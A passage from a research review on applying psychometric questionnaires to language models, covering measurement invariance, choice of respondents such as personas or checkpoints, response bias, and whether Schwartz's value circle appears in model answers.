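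Like Yang and Ma's reanalysis, these results support the claim that a failed test often makes little difference to a ranking. But raw and aligned scores can agree because both contain the same bias, and Bratt found a likely case. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in one survey round replaced interviews with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust fell in those countries but not in the ones that kept interviewers, and it recovered in the next round, when interviews returned. People probably express more trust to an interviewer than in private.

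The alignment method did not detect this. Among the countries that took part in all three rounds, it flagged 6.9% of the social trust parameters in the pandemic round, compared with 7.6% in the round before and 11.4% in the round after. The results for political trust followed a similar pattern. As with the drifts described earlier, a change that moves all the items together can look like a change in the latent mean. Bratt uses the case to dispute the claim by Leitgöb and colleagues that invariance "simply guarantees" that measures are comparable. He is right that it does not, but the case does not show that failing an invariance test is harmless.

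*The mismeasure of comparability* and *Don't let MI be misunderstood* both suggest asking what causes non-invariance. For example, the low intercepts of the homosexuality item in some Muslim-majority countries could reflect people's real attitudes, or people could be hiding their tolerance from interviewers. An anonymous survey might distinguish these two explanations.

### Two models' security scores

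Suppose model A averages 4.6 on Schwartz's security portraits and model B averages 4.2. Meuleman and colleagues would need evidence that the portraits measure security on the same scale in both models before concluding that A values security more. To test this, a researcher would collect many varied answers from each model, fit a factor model for ordered answers, and check that enough items have equal loadings, thresholds and intercepts in both models. If a model gives nearly every portrait a 5 or a 6, this test may be uninformative for the reason Welzel gives.

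On Welzel's approach, the researcher could define security as the average of the portraits and then check that it predicts relevant behaviour, such as how often a model recommends insurance or refuses to run risky code. This requires many models. With only two, the correlation between score and behaviour is uninformative because it is always 1 or −1 unless the models tie. Kusano and colleagues would also want the researcher to state in advance what the score should and should not correlate with. Fischer and colleagues' criticism suggests that the behavioural measure must also not share a bias with the questionnaire. Another set of ratings from 1 to 6 would be a poor choice, because a model that tends to agree would score high on both.

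Robitzsch and Lüdtke would expect an argument that each portrait measures security when a language model answers it, but they would not require a passed invariance test. The argument is needed more for a portrait about living in safe surroundings than for a portrait about a strong state, because a language model has no surroundings in the ordinary sense. If removing the portrait about surroundings makes the difference of 0.4 disappear, the conclusion depends on the argument for keeping that portrait.

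The requirements are stricter still if each model counts as one respondent from a larger family of models. Sočan's *Beyond Scalar Invariance* shows that equal loadings and intercepts are then not enough to compare two respondents' scores. Their groups must also have the same latent mean and reliability. Suppose one family averages 3.5 on security, another averages 4.5, and the scores have a reliability of 0.8 in both. If a model from each family scores 4.4, the best estimates of their true scores are 3.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 4.22 and 4.5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 4.42, because part of each score's distance from its family's average is probably measurement error.

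A researcher needs none of this to make the narrower claim that model A rated the security portraits 0.4 points higher than model B. That claim describes only the answers, and they can support it by repeating the questionnaire with different wordings.

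## Who counts as a respondent when a language model is measured?

To test whether the security portraits work the same way in models A and B, a researcher needs many varied answers from each model. In an ordinary survey, each respondent is a person, and answers vary because people differ. With a language model, the researcher has to create the variation, and it isn't obvious what should vary. That choice determines what the resulting factors describe.

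Factor analysis starts from the covariances between items. For items j and k and N respondents,

cov(j, k) = (1/N) Σᵢ (x_ij − x̄_j)(x_ik − x̄_k)

where x_ij is respondent i's answer to item j, and x̄_j is the average answer to that item. If a single model always gives the same answers, each answer equals its item's average and every term in the sum is zero. Asking 500 times gives 500 identical rows and still no covariance. This happens under what Ye and colleagues call greedy decoding, in which the model always produces the most probable next token. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, notes that answers can differ between calls even at the least random setting, because of rounding errors or because the provider has silently updated the model. A factor analysis of such differences would be an analysis of the computing equipment.

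### Five possible respondents

If each model is a respondent, a positive covariance between two items means that models that rate one item high tend to rate the other high too. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in questionnaire scores. They linked it partly to how readily models claim inner experiences. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), which tested 56 models, attributes their apparent consistency to response bias. Either way, the component describes differences between models and does not necessarily describe anything inside a single model.

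If each persona is a respondent, the covariance shows which ratings go together when one model plays different characters, so it reflects what the model has learned about people. For example, if a model has learned from its training text that devout characters are usually obedient, its ratings on religion and obedience items will correlate across personas, regardless of how it answers without a persona.

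A third option is to treat each prompt wording as a respondent. A positive covariance between two ratings then means that rewordings that raise one tend to raise the other. Lin cites work in which changing the label "Case 1" to "(A)" altered models' moral judgements. If a format change raises both benevolence and power ratings, the resulting factor is probably a response bias. Wordings are therefore useful for estimating measurement error but provide poor evidence of how values are organised.

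A researcher can also sample answers repeatedly from one model with one prompt. If the researcher sends each item in a separate request, the answers are independent, so the expected covariance between any two items is zero. Factor analysis would then find no common factor, however coherent the model's values were. If all the items share one conversation, each answer depends on the ones before it. An early 6 may make later 6s more likely, either because the model is continuing a consistent character or because it is repeating a number. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, therefore measured how much splitting the questionnaire across requests changes a model's scores on 12 subscales.

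Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, is also a problem. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) simulated participants for 14 psychology studies. At low temperature, the answers hardly varied and the estimated effects were too large. Higher temperatures produced more unusable answers.

Finally, each checkpoint from a training run could be a respondent. The covariance then shows which items move together during training. But any two items with a steady trend will correlate. If a benevolence rating climbs steadily from 3 to 5 over twenty checkpoints while a power rating falls steadily from 4 to 2, the correlation is close to −1, even if separate parts of the training data caused the two changes. Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly the same network, so twenty of them provide much less information than twenty unrelated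 models.

### Differences between models and within one model

The choice of respondent can completely change the answer. Suppose three models each play the same four personas and rate two benevolence items, one about caring for friends and one about being dependable. Each cell in the table gives the two ratings.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
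| Persona 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Persona 3 | 3, 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Persona 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Average | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The items correlate perfectly across the three model averages but not at all within each model, where a persona's rating on caring doesn't predict its rating on dependability. Perhaps the models differ only in how readily they give high ratings.

Pooling all twelve rows mixes the two results. The total covariance is the covariance between the model averages plus the average covariance within models, here 2/3 + 0. Each item's total variance is 2/3 + 1, so the pooled correlation is (2/3)/(5/3) = 0.4, which describes neither the models nor the personas. Conversely, if the items correlated strongly across personas but every model had the same averages, a study of models would show no factor.

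Psychologists know this as the difference between variation among people and variation within one person. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, argues that a standard measurement model explains why people differ, but that its latent variable does not thereby explain anything that happens inside an individual. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within people. Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models.

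A correlation across people does not always hold within each person. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes a comparison of six samples in which people who felt more fear also avoided more. Within individuals, however, the correlation between fear and avoidance varied widely, and for a few people it was negative.

Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, applied invariance tests to single people. In their data, 22 students rated themselves on 30 adjectives every day for 90 days. Adolf and colleagues treated three of the students as three groups, with days as the cases, and assumed that the same two factors, extraversion and agreeableness, applied to all three. For every pair of students, the fit criteria favoured equal loadings and unequal intercepts. A researcher could therefore compare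 how these students' states varied from day to day, but could not conclude that one student was more agreeable than another.

Two checkpoints are much like two of those students, in that each is a group whose cases have to come from variation within it.

### Few models, and related ones

When each model counts as one respondent, researchers soon run short of respondents. A common guideline for factor analysis is ten respondents per item or at least 300 in total. At ten per item, Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire would need 570 models in each group. With fewer respondents than items, the covariance matrix has no inverse, and the usual estimation method fails. Plisiecki and colleagues switched to principal component analysis for questionnaires where this happened. Refusals made the shortage worse, and only two of the 50 models answered every item on one questionnaire about coping with stress.

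The models are not independent either, because many start from the same base model or learn from overlapping text. *PhyloLM* (2024) used tools from genetics to reconstruct family trees of language models, and it recovered the known tree exactly for five models descended from Mistral's. Unlike in biology, the ancestors are often still in use and can end up in the same sample as their descendants.

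A standard formula gives a sense of the loss. If n models come in families of m, and scores within a family correlate at ρ, the average score is about as precise as one from

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. Fifty models in families of five, with ρ = 0.8, are worth about twelve. Linguists face the same problem because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that giving each language family its own intercept in a regression captures only part of the dependence, because some members of a family are more closely related than others. Phylogenetic models use the whole tree instead.

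A model's developer is a poor proxy for its lineage. On Plisiecki and colleagues' main component, where scores ran from −10.34 to 8.05, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored −7.54, so it would have been wrong to treat all of Google's models as near copies on that component.

Repeated runs don't solve the shortage of respondents, because counting them as independent respondents is what statisticians call pseudoreplication. Lin compares it to a reading experiment in which one participant reads 40 sentences, which gives 40 observations of one person. Suppose a researcher samples each of two checkpoints 500 times with one prompt, the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the averages differ by 0.1. The standard error is 0.5 × √(2/500), or about 0.03, so the difference looks highly significant. But if rewording the prompt typically moves each checkpoint's average by 0.3,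 independently of the other's, the standard error for a comparison that should hold across wordings is about 0.42. The runs are therefore strong evidence that the checkpoints differ on that prompt, but almost no evidence that they differ on other wordings.

### Two tests of simulated populations

A researcher can create as many personas as needed, but they may not behave like a population. In *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini impersonate about 300 British adults in each of four studies and compared the answers with those of real samples of similar size. The prompts specified age and gender, and in three of the studies also ethnicity. The researchers then fitted multi-group factor models with the real and simulated respondents as the two groups. The table gives CFI first and RMSEA second.

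| Scale | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing climate change | 0.894, 0.099 | 0.853, 0.113 | 0.762, 0.139 | 0.000, 0.287 |
| Confidence with computers | 0.953, 0.084 | 0.937, 0.096 | 0.906, 0.115 | 0.819, 0.156 |
| Shame about using AI | 0.980, 0.063 | 0.972, 0.070 | 0.961, 0.079 | 0.000, 0.409 |
| Anxiety about AI | 0.962, 0.078 | 0.956, 0.082 | 0.949, 0.086 | 0.390, 0.281 |

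The abstract overstates the results when it reports "consistent configural and metric invariance". The climate scale failed at the configural step. The computer scale's CFI fell by 0.016 at the metric step, more than the 0.010 limit set by Cipriani and colleagues. The shame scale missed the same limit by 0.001 at the scalar step, though they counted it as a pass. Only the anxiety scale met the limits for both metric and scalar invariance, and no scale came close to strict invariance.

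The two scales that did best were new ones that the researchers had built by factor-analysing simulated answers. The researchers suggest that a model interprets items in a more standardised way than people do, so scales built on its answers generalise better. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that they had selected items that already formed clean factors in the simulated data. Still, it is notable that the factors reappeared in the human samples.

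It is less clear what varied between the simulated people. In the computer study, each one matched a real respondent in age and gender. Simulated and real scores on the same subscale correlated at only 0.20 to 0.34, and simulated scores on one subscale correlated about as highly with real scores on another. For example, simulated confidence in communicating correlated at 0.30 with real confidence in communicating and at 0.35 with real confidence in solving problems. The simulated scores seem to reflect a general association between demographics and confidence with computers, and little about particular skills.

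Much of the remaining variation may be sampling noise. Cipriani and colleagues, crediting a correspondent, acknowledge that treating such noise as individual differences is a "category error". Noise can still produce factors that fit well, because each request contained the whole questionnaire and earlier answers could influence later ones. Fit indices can't distinguish the resulting consistency from a stable difference between personas.

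In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, simulate 685 respondents in each of 30 countries from the European Social Survey. The models answered 42 questions, and the main prompts described each person using 20 background variables. The median within-country correlation between simulated and real answers was no higher than 0.028 under any combination of model and prompt. An ordinary regression on five demographic variables reached 0.210, so the background information did contain a usable signal.

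When Wang ran the Qwen simulation again, 95% of the variance within countries was random variation between runs. This is a serious problem for factor analysis. If only 5% of each item's variance comes from the persona, and the noise is independent across items, two items can correlate at no more than 0.05, even if they measure the same thing. A correlation that small would need about 1,500 personas to reach statistical significance. Averaging 100 runs for each persona would raise the persona's share of the variance from 5% to 84%.

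The country's name mattered much more than the individual details. Adding it to a description of age, birth year and gender raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Pooling personas from all 30 countries would therefore produce factors that partly reflect the model's assumptions about countries.

Wang's study also shows that an answer format can produce what looks like a failure of invariance. Most prompts gave the scale only as a range of numbers, such as 1–5. Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions, and 10 of those were among the 13 reverse-coded questions, where a higher number means less of what the question asks about. (Unlike a reverse-keyed item, such a question can have ordinary wording, with only its numbers running the other way.) On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, Qwen's results had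 a correlation of −0.82 with the real country averages.

In a further experiment with 22 questions, Wang labeled the two ends of the scale in words. With numbers alone, adding the country's name improved the rankings on ordinary questions and worsened them on reverse-coded ones. With the labels, it improved both, including eight of the ten reverse-coded questions in the main comparison. Llama showed the same pattern. The median within-country correlation also rose, from 0.010 to 0.079. In a factor model, an item whose scale the language model reverses would have a loading with the wrong sign. A researcher might conclude that the value has a different structure in the model, although a few words in the prompt would fix the problem.

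These are small or older models, and stronger ones may play personas more consistently. Richer descriptions might help too, but if a prompt describes someone as highly benevolent, high benevolence ratings mainly show that the model followed the instruction. Lin warns about the same problem with prompts that ask how a highly conscientious person would plan a week.

### Which respondents suit which comparison

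When a study compares two particular models, the models are the groups. Personas are the most suitable respondents, provided that both models play the same ones and that differences between the personas are stable across repeated runs. The researcher should also vary the prompt wording, but treat wordings as a source of error. If the claim is about a class of models, such as open models compared with proprietary ones, the models have to be the respondents. Lin suggests using at least 20 models to get stable estimates of how much models vary. That is still far fewer than factor analysis needs. Lin treats results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only.

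Personas can also serve as respondents when a researcher compares two checkpoints. The same personas answer at both checkpoints, so the answers are paired and the researcher should not treat them as separate samples. One solution is to fit a single factor model to both sets of answers and let each item's error at one checkpoint correlate with its error at the other. Intermediate checkpoints can show when a score changed, but they can't replace the personas as respondents.

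A claim about a model's values usually concerns its default answers, meaning those it gives without a persona. Passing an invariance test across personas supports such a claim only if the default answers follow the same measurement model. If fine-tuning changed the default rating of one item by two points but left every persona's rating of that item unchanged, the persona test would not detect the change. Researchers can check whether the loadings and intercepts estimated from the personas could plausibly produce the pattern of default ratings.

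When two languages are compared, the same model and personas can answer in both, which is an advantage over most human surveys. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses a simpler version of this design without personas, matching Chinese and English answers by model, repeat, questionnaire and item. It subtracts one rating from the other and separately counts the items that a model answers in only one language. The subtraction shows that an answer changed, but it doesn't test for differential item functioning, because the latent level may have changed too. Personas make that test possible, but translating their descriptions can change the characters, in addition to any change in the questions from translating the questionnaire. A researcher can separate the two effects by keeping the descriptions in one language and translating only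 the questionnaire.

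## Do value and personality questionnaires measure the same things in models as in people?

Personas can supply the varied answers that factor analysis needs, but those answers may be organised differently from people's. Before anyone compares a model's scores with a person's, the questionnaire should at least have configural invariance, so that the same items reflect the same latent variables in both. Most tests of this have used personality questionnaires, which usually measure the Big Five, broad traits found in many human samples: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

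### The first factor analyses

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 (70B). Each model answered as 100 personas, each described in a few short statements, such as being vegan and working in marketing. The researchers then fitted the factor models that psychologists use for people. The table shows the CFI, which is usually required to be at least 0.95, when the models answered all the items in one conversation.

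| | Each trait as one factor | Each trait with three facets | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

(The human figure in the last column comes from a different Big Five questionnaire, with 50 items.)

No model's answers fitted well enough for Sühr and colleagues to go on to multi-group tests. But people's answers also fell short of 0.95, and GPT-4 did about as well as people when each trait was a single factor. The clearest difference is in the middle column, where each trait has three facets (for extraversion, these are sociability, assertiveness and energy). Adding the facets improved the fit for people but made it much worse for GPT-4. When the researchers added a latent variable for agreement, the fit for people became roughly acceptable, but estimation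 failed for every model. That failure alone is weak evidence, because 100 personas is a small sample for 60 items.

The usual reliability statistic would have hidden the problem. Cronbach's alpha depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r̄, after the scorer has flipped the reverse-keyed ones:

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Alpha was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2, compared with 0.87 for people. A high alpha shows that answers to the items are correlated, but not that the trait causes the correlation.

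*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared answers from 365 British adults with about 400 sets of answers from each of three OpenAI models. The 60-item questionnaire's six-dimension personality structure had a mediocre fit to the human answers (CFI 0.75, RMSEA 0.07). For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the software estimated correlations above 1, which are impossible, and for GPT-4 it found no solution. The researchers couldn't analyse GPT-4 Turbo because it never varied its answers to some items. When they let the software search for factors freely, the first factor for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whichever trait those items were meant to measure.

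The average scores did not show this. On a separate scale of dark traits, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which might have led a researcher to call the model unsafe. But its cruelty scores were positively correlated with its scores on honesty and humility (0.40), while in people the correlation is negative (−0.33). The cruelty items therefore probably did not measure cruelty in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

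Peereboom and colleagues used repeated samples at different temperatures, without personas, so the absence of personality factors is partly expected. The factor made of reverse-keyed items is more informative, because independent noise would not produce it. It suggests that the samples differed mainly in how they used the answer scale.

### Traits and response bias in 56 models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff examined this possibility on a much larger scale in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They treated each of 56 models as one respondent and asked every item in a new conversation. Their equation for respondent i's answer to item j is

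x_ij = m + k_j(η_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

where m is the midpoint of the scale, η_i is the respondent's level on the trait and ε_ij is noise. The keying k_j is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b_i is positive for a respondent who leans towards high answers and negative for one who leans towards low ones. This is a factor model with a second latent variable for response bias, in which every trait loading is 1 or −1.

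If the researcher averages each respondent's answers to the ordinary items (F) and to the reverse-keyed items (R), most of the noise cancels out:

F_i = η_i + b_i

R_i = 2m − η_i + b_i

On a five-point scale, a respondent with a neuroticism of 4 and no bias toward agreeing averages 4 on items about worrying and 2 on items about staying calm. A respondent with a neuroticism of 3 and an agreement bias of 1 averages 4 on both.

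The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions and the bias moves them together, so if the two are unrelated across respondents, the covariance is

cov(F, R) = σ_b² − σ_η²

where σ_b² and σ_η² are the variances of the bias and the trait. A negative correlation between the averages means that respondents differ more in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ more in bias. Because F and R each have a variance of σ_η² + σ_b², the correlation ρ also gives the share of the variance that comes from bias, which is (1 + ρ)/2.

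Meyer and colleagues applied this to a 300-item Big Five questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. For the five traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Bias thus accounted for 9–16% of the variance between people and 81–90% of the variance between models. Five of the 56 models gave the same number for all 300 items, but without them the models' correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74.

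These percentages are shares of the differences between respondents, so they also depend on how much the trait varies. If developers had trained all their models to be equally agreeable, even a small bias would account for most of the remaining differences. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint of every scale. Models that were all highly agreeable would have clustered near the top of the agreeableness scale.

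More capable models showed less bias, but the trend was weak. Among 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlations between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25, and none was significant. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the human median for openness and extraversion. The human median includes some random noise, so it overstates people's bias. Compared with the human average, in which this noise cancels out, the proprietary models were more biased on all five traits.

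The bias also explains why some questionnaires look reliable when models answer them. Meyer and colleagues used 29 instruments, made up of 24 measures of risk-taking and five personality traits, each counted as one instrument. Some of the risk measures were behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, where a model that always picks option B can seem to like risk if B is usually the risky option. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items in models, compared with −0.41 in people. When instruments had few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 in models. On balanced instruments, the items hardly correlated and alpha could be negative.

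Meyer and colleagues checked several other explanations for the pattern. It changed little when they showed the model its earlier answers, flipped the order of the options, read the answers from the model's probabilities, or excluded reverse-keyed items that contain a negation. A tendency to please the user doesn't explain it well either, since some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones.

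The study covers personality and risk, not values, so its percentages may not apply to Schwartz's questionnaire. But models looked most consistent on instruments that, like Schwartz's, have no reverse-keyed items. A high alpha for a model's benevolence ratings is therefore poor evidence that they reflect benevolence. A bias that items share can also produce loadings above 0.50, which *AI Psychometrics* (2026) reports in answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 and treats as evidence that the items measure the intended variables.

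The results differ when models answer as personas. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) had 11 models answer a 44-item Big Five questionnaire this way and reports average alphas of 0.79 to 0.86 for the five traits, about the same as in people. Some items are reverse-keyed, so a tendency to agree with every item would not produce such values. Models can evidently keep a character's answers to opposite items consistent, even though bias dominates the differences between models' default answers. Yet the persona scores correlated at only about 0.06 to 0.07 with the behaviour they were supposed to predict.

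### What else models differ in

Models' questionnaire scores may have more in common than response bias. Plisiecki and colleagues tried to interpret the component that accounted for 47.1% of the variance across 45 questionnaires, some of them about values; the next component accounted for only 12.0%. Bias towards high or low answers may contribute to the main component, but some items correlated positively with it and others negatively, which a uniform bias would not produce.

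When Plisiecki and colleagues told the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less about items on topics such as mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score that gave extra weight to such items correlated at 0.864 with the main component. This is partly why they link the component to claims of inner experience and call it the Pinocchio dimension.

They then asked three psychology interns to rate 300 items, without telling them the hypothesis. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, and items that are socially desirable to endorse tended to correlate negatively. In a joint analysis, social desirability had the larger coefficient (−0.41, compared with 0.23 for inner life). Six rated properties together explained 22.1% of the variation between items, so the component is mostly unexplained. The interpretation at least fits the format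 of value portraits, in which a model rates how similar it is to a person. Two models with the same priorities could give different ratings because one more readily describes itself in human terms.

The large component that models share doesn't show that they differ much, because Plisiecki and colleagues standardised the scores on each questionnaire, which makes small and large differences count equally. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested 244 models from 49 families on the Big Five. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more, so they were practically one factor. Unsuitable items don't fully explain this result, because Zierahn and colleagues had adapted the items for language models and judged their content adequate, which they had not done for the original human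 versions.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers to the 240 ordinary rating items produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Alpha was at least 0.93 for each factor, and the factors were almost identical in the first 15 runs and the last 15.

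However, the same 25 models supplied both halves, so the agreement between them mainly shows that the answers are repeatable. Better evidence is that the five factors mostly reappeared when Contreras left out one developer's models at a time, although the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's models. The confirmatory fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.528 when each item could reflect only one factor and 0.646 when items could reflect several. With only 25 independent respondents and so many items, it is hard to say whether the factors are wrong or the sample is too small.

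Contreras also tested whether the scores correspond to behaviour, using 2,500 replies that the same models wrote to everyday prompts. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the replies. The correlation between the models' questionnaire scores and these ratings averaged 0.09. The highest was 0.40, for verbosity. For guardedness it was −0.14, even though human raters and AI judges agreed fairly well about which models were guarded (0.63). Writing items that suit language models is therefore not enough to make the scores match behaviour. For example, a questionnaire about refusals can measure how a model describes its refusals without measuring how often it refuses.

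### Recognising what an item measures

The studies so far provide little evidence about values in particular. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested eight open models on Schwartz's ten values as well as the Big Five. On the 40-item version of the portrait questionnaire, the value an item was meant to measure explained 53% of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with 23% expected by chance. Judged by this result alone, the items seem to work as Schwartz intended.

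Song and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in ordinary replies. They used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and had also completed a values questionnaire. A reply counted as expressing benevolence, for example, if people who scored high on benevolence tended to identify with it. The researchers calculated the probability that each model assigned to each reply. The value that a reply expressed explained no more of the variation in these probabilities than chance would. The ranking of values from the probabilities correlated at 0.31 with the ranking from the 40-item questionnaire, while the rankings from the 40-item and 21-item questionnaires correlated at 0.74.

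A possible reason is that models can easily recognise what the questionnaire items measure. Song and colleagues showed models an item and asked whether it measured a given value or trait. The models' F1 scores were between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires, but 0.09 on the everyday replies. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. A model that recognises three items as benevolence items can rate them similarly without having any stable priority that affects its advice.

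To test this, Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make their subject less obvious. For example, they replaced "talkative" with a description of someone who keeps talking after everyone else has run out of things to say. For the Big Five, the share of variation explained by the intended trait fell from 49% to 24%. For Schwartz's values, it fell only from 53% to 43%, and it fell in just five of the eight models. But the rewritten value items were still easy to recognise, with F1 dropping only from 0.70 to 0.63, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the value structure depends on recognition.

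The comparison with everyday replies also has a weakness. The probability a model assigns to a reply depends heavily on the reply's length and wording, which could hide a modest effect of values. Even when Song and colleagues replaced the probabilities with people's ratings of the replies, the intended value explained only 8.4% of the variation, compared with 2.3% by chance. Still, people's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with, so the replies contain some information about values that the models' probabilities did not reflect.

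Personas widened the gap between questionnaire answers and reply probabilities. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as, for example, an older or left-wing person, and compared the resulting changes with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.60 for the 40-item questionnaire and −0.03 for the reply probabilities. A persona's plausible survey answers may therefore reveal little about how the model would behave in that role.

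*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in 13 models. Scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality correlated with one another as they do in people, which researchers often accept as evidence of validity. But models with higher sexism scores did not use more sexist language in reference letters, and some correlations between test scores and behaviour were strongly negative. Reversing the order of the answer options also changed 81% of one model's answers to the sexism test.

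### Recovering Schwartz's circle

The best evidence that value questionnaires keep their structure in language models comes from Rozen and colleagues' test of Schwartz's circle. They gave the 57-item questionnaire to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and collected 300 sets of answers from each model under each of several prompts. For each combination of model and prompt, they drew a map that places values close together if their scores correlate. They then aligned it with a map based on 53,472 people and added up the squared distances between matching values. This sum, the misfit, would be 0 if the maps were identical.

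| What the prompt added | Range of misfit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| A persona that the model had written | 0.22–0.58 |
| A value to emphasise | 0.10–0.23 |

With nothing added to the prompt, the models either gave nearly the same answers every time or rated items for the same value inconsistently. Rozen and colleagues conclude that models are not like individuals with a coherent set of priorities. But when the prompt told a model to answer as someone who, for example, obeys all rules and laws, the circle of values appeared in all six models.

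This result is only partly circular, because the prompt named just one of the 19 values, in wording from a different questionnaire, and the model had to work out the ratings for the other 18. In five of the six models, the named value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle slightly lower, and values on the opposite side lowest. The scores roughly followed a cosine curve around the circle.

That regularity is enough to produce the whole circle. Suppose a model that is told to emphasise the value at angle a gives the value at angle v a score of cos(v − a), and the researcher uses prompts spread evenly around the circle. The average of every score over the prompts is zero, and for two values at angles v and w,

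cov = average over a of cos(v − a) cos(w − a) = ½ cos(v − w)

Each score has a variance of ½, so the correlation is cos(v − w). It is close to 1 for neighbouring values, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. A model can therefore produce these correlations using only information about which values resemble the one in the prompt and which conflict with it.

Some prompts that named no value did almost as well. Gemma 2 27B had a misfit of 0.15 when given demographic descriptions and 0.17 when told which values to emphasise, and Gemma 2 9B reached 0.12 with names alone. Without values in the prompt, the models also had to supply the differences in priorities between characters. This makes it harder to attribute the circle to the instructions, although names worked much less well for Gemini Pro and Llama.

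Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, inferred values from free text instead of questionnaires. One language model split each text into short statements of opinion, and another, fine-tuned for the task, judged whether each statement supported or opposed a value. When they applied this method to replies from 17 models, neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle correlated positively across the models and distant ones negatively, as expected. With ordinary questionnaires, almost all the correlations were positive, which is what a shared response bias would produce. Centring the questionnaire scores did not produce the expected pattern.

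Free-text answers avoid the bias that comes with an answer scale, but a judge has to score them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their judge, a fine-tuned model, learned during training how values relate to one another, and that this may explain the more orderly results. If the judge tends to treat any statement in favour of rules as support for both conformity and security, those two scores will correlate whatever the 17 models are like.

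Some evidence suggests that the text-based scores carry real information. A simple classifier predicted which models were safer with 86% accuracy using these scores, compared with 57% using questionnaire scores. However, these are the best results among several value theories, and with only 17 models, accuracy varied widely across data splits.

### Values or knowledge of values?

A model could reproduce the circle because its training data include descriptions of Schwartz's theory. It could also have learned from ordinary writing that people who love adventure tend to worry less about safety. Either kind of knowledge would let it answer the questionnaire convincingly as a miser or a philanthropist, so its answers may reveal little about the model's own values.

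The same explanation doesn't quite fit human samples. People may also know which values go together, but nobody tells them which one to emphasise, and their scores predict other things about them, such as which replies they identified with in the data Song and colleagues used.

The values form an imperfect circle in people's answers. A model that had learned mainly from the theory should space them more evenly than people do, while a model that had learned from people's writing should reproduce some of the irregularities. Rozen and colleagues suggest comparing checkpoints to find out whether the structure appears in pre-training or later.

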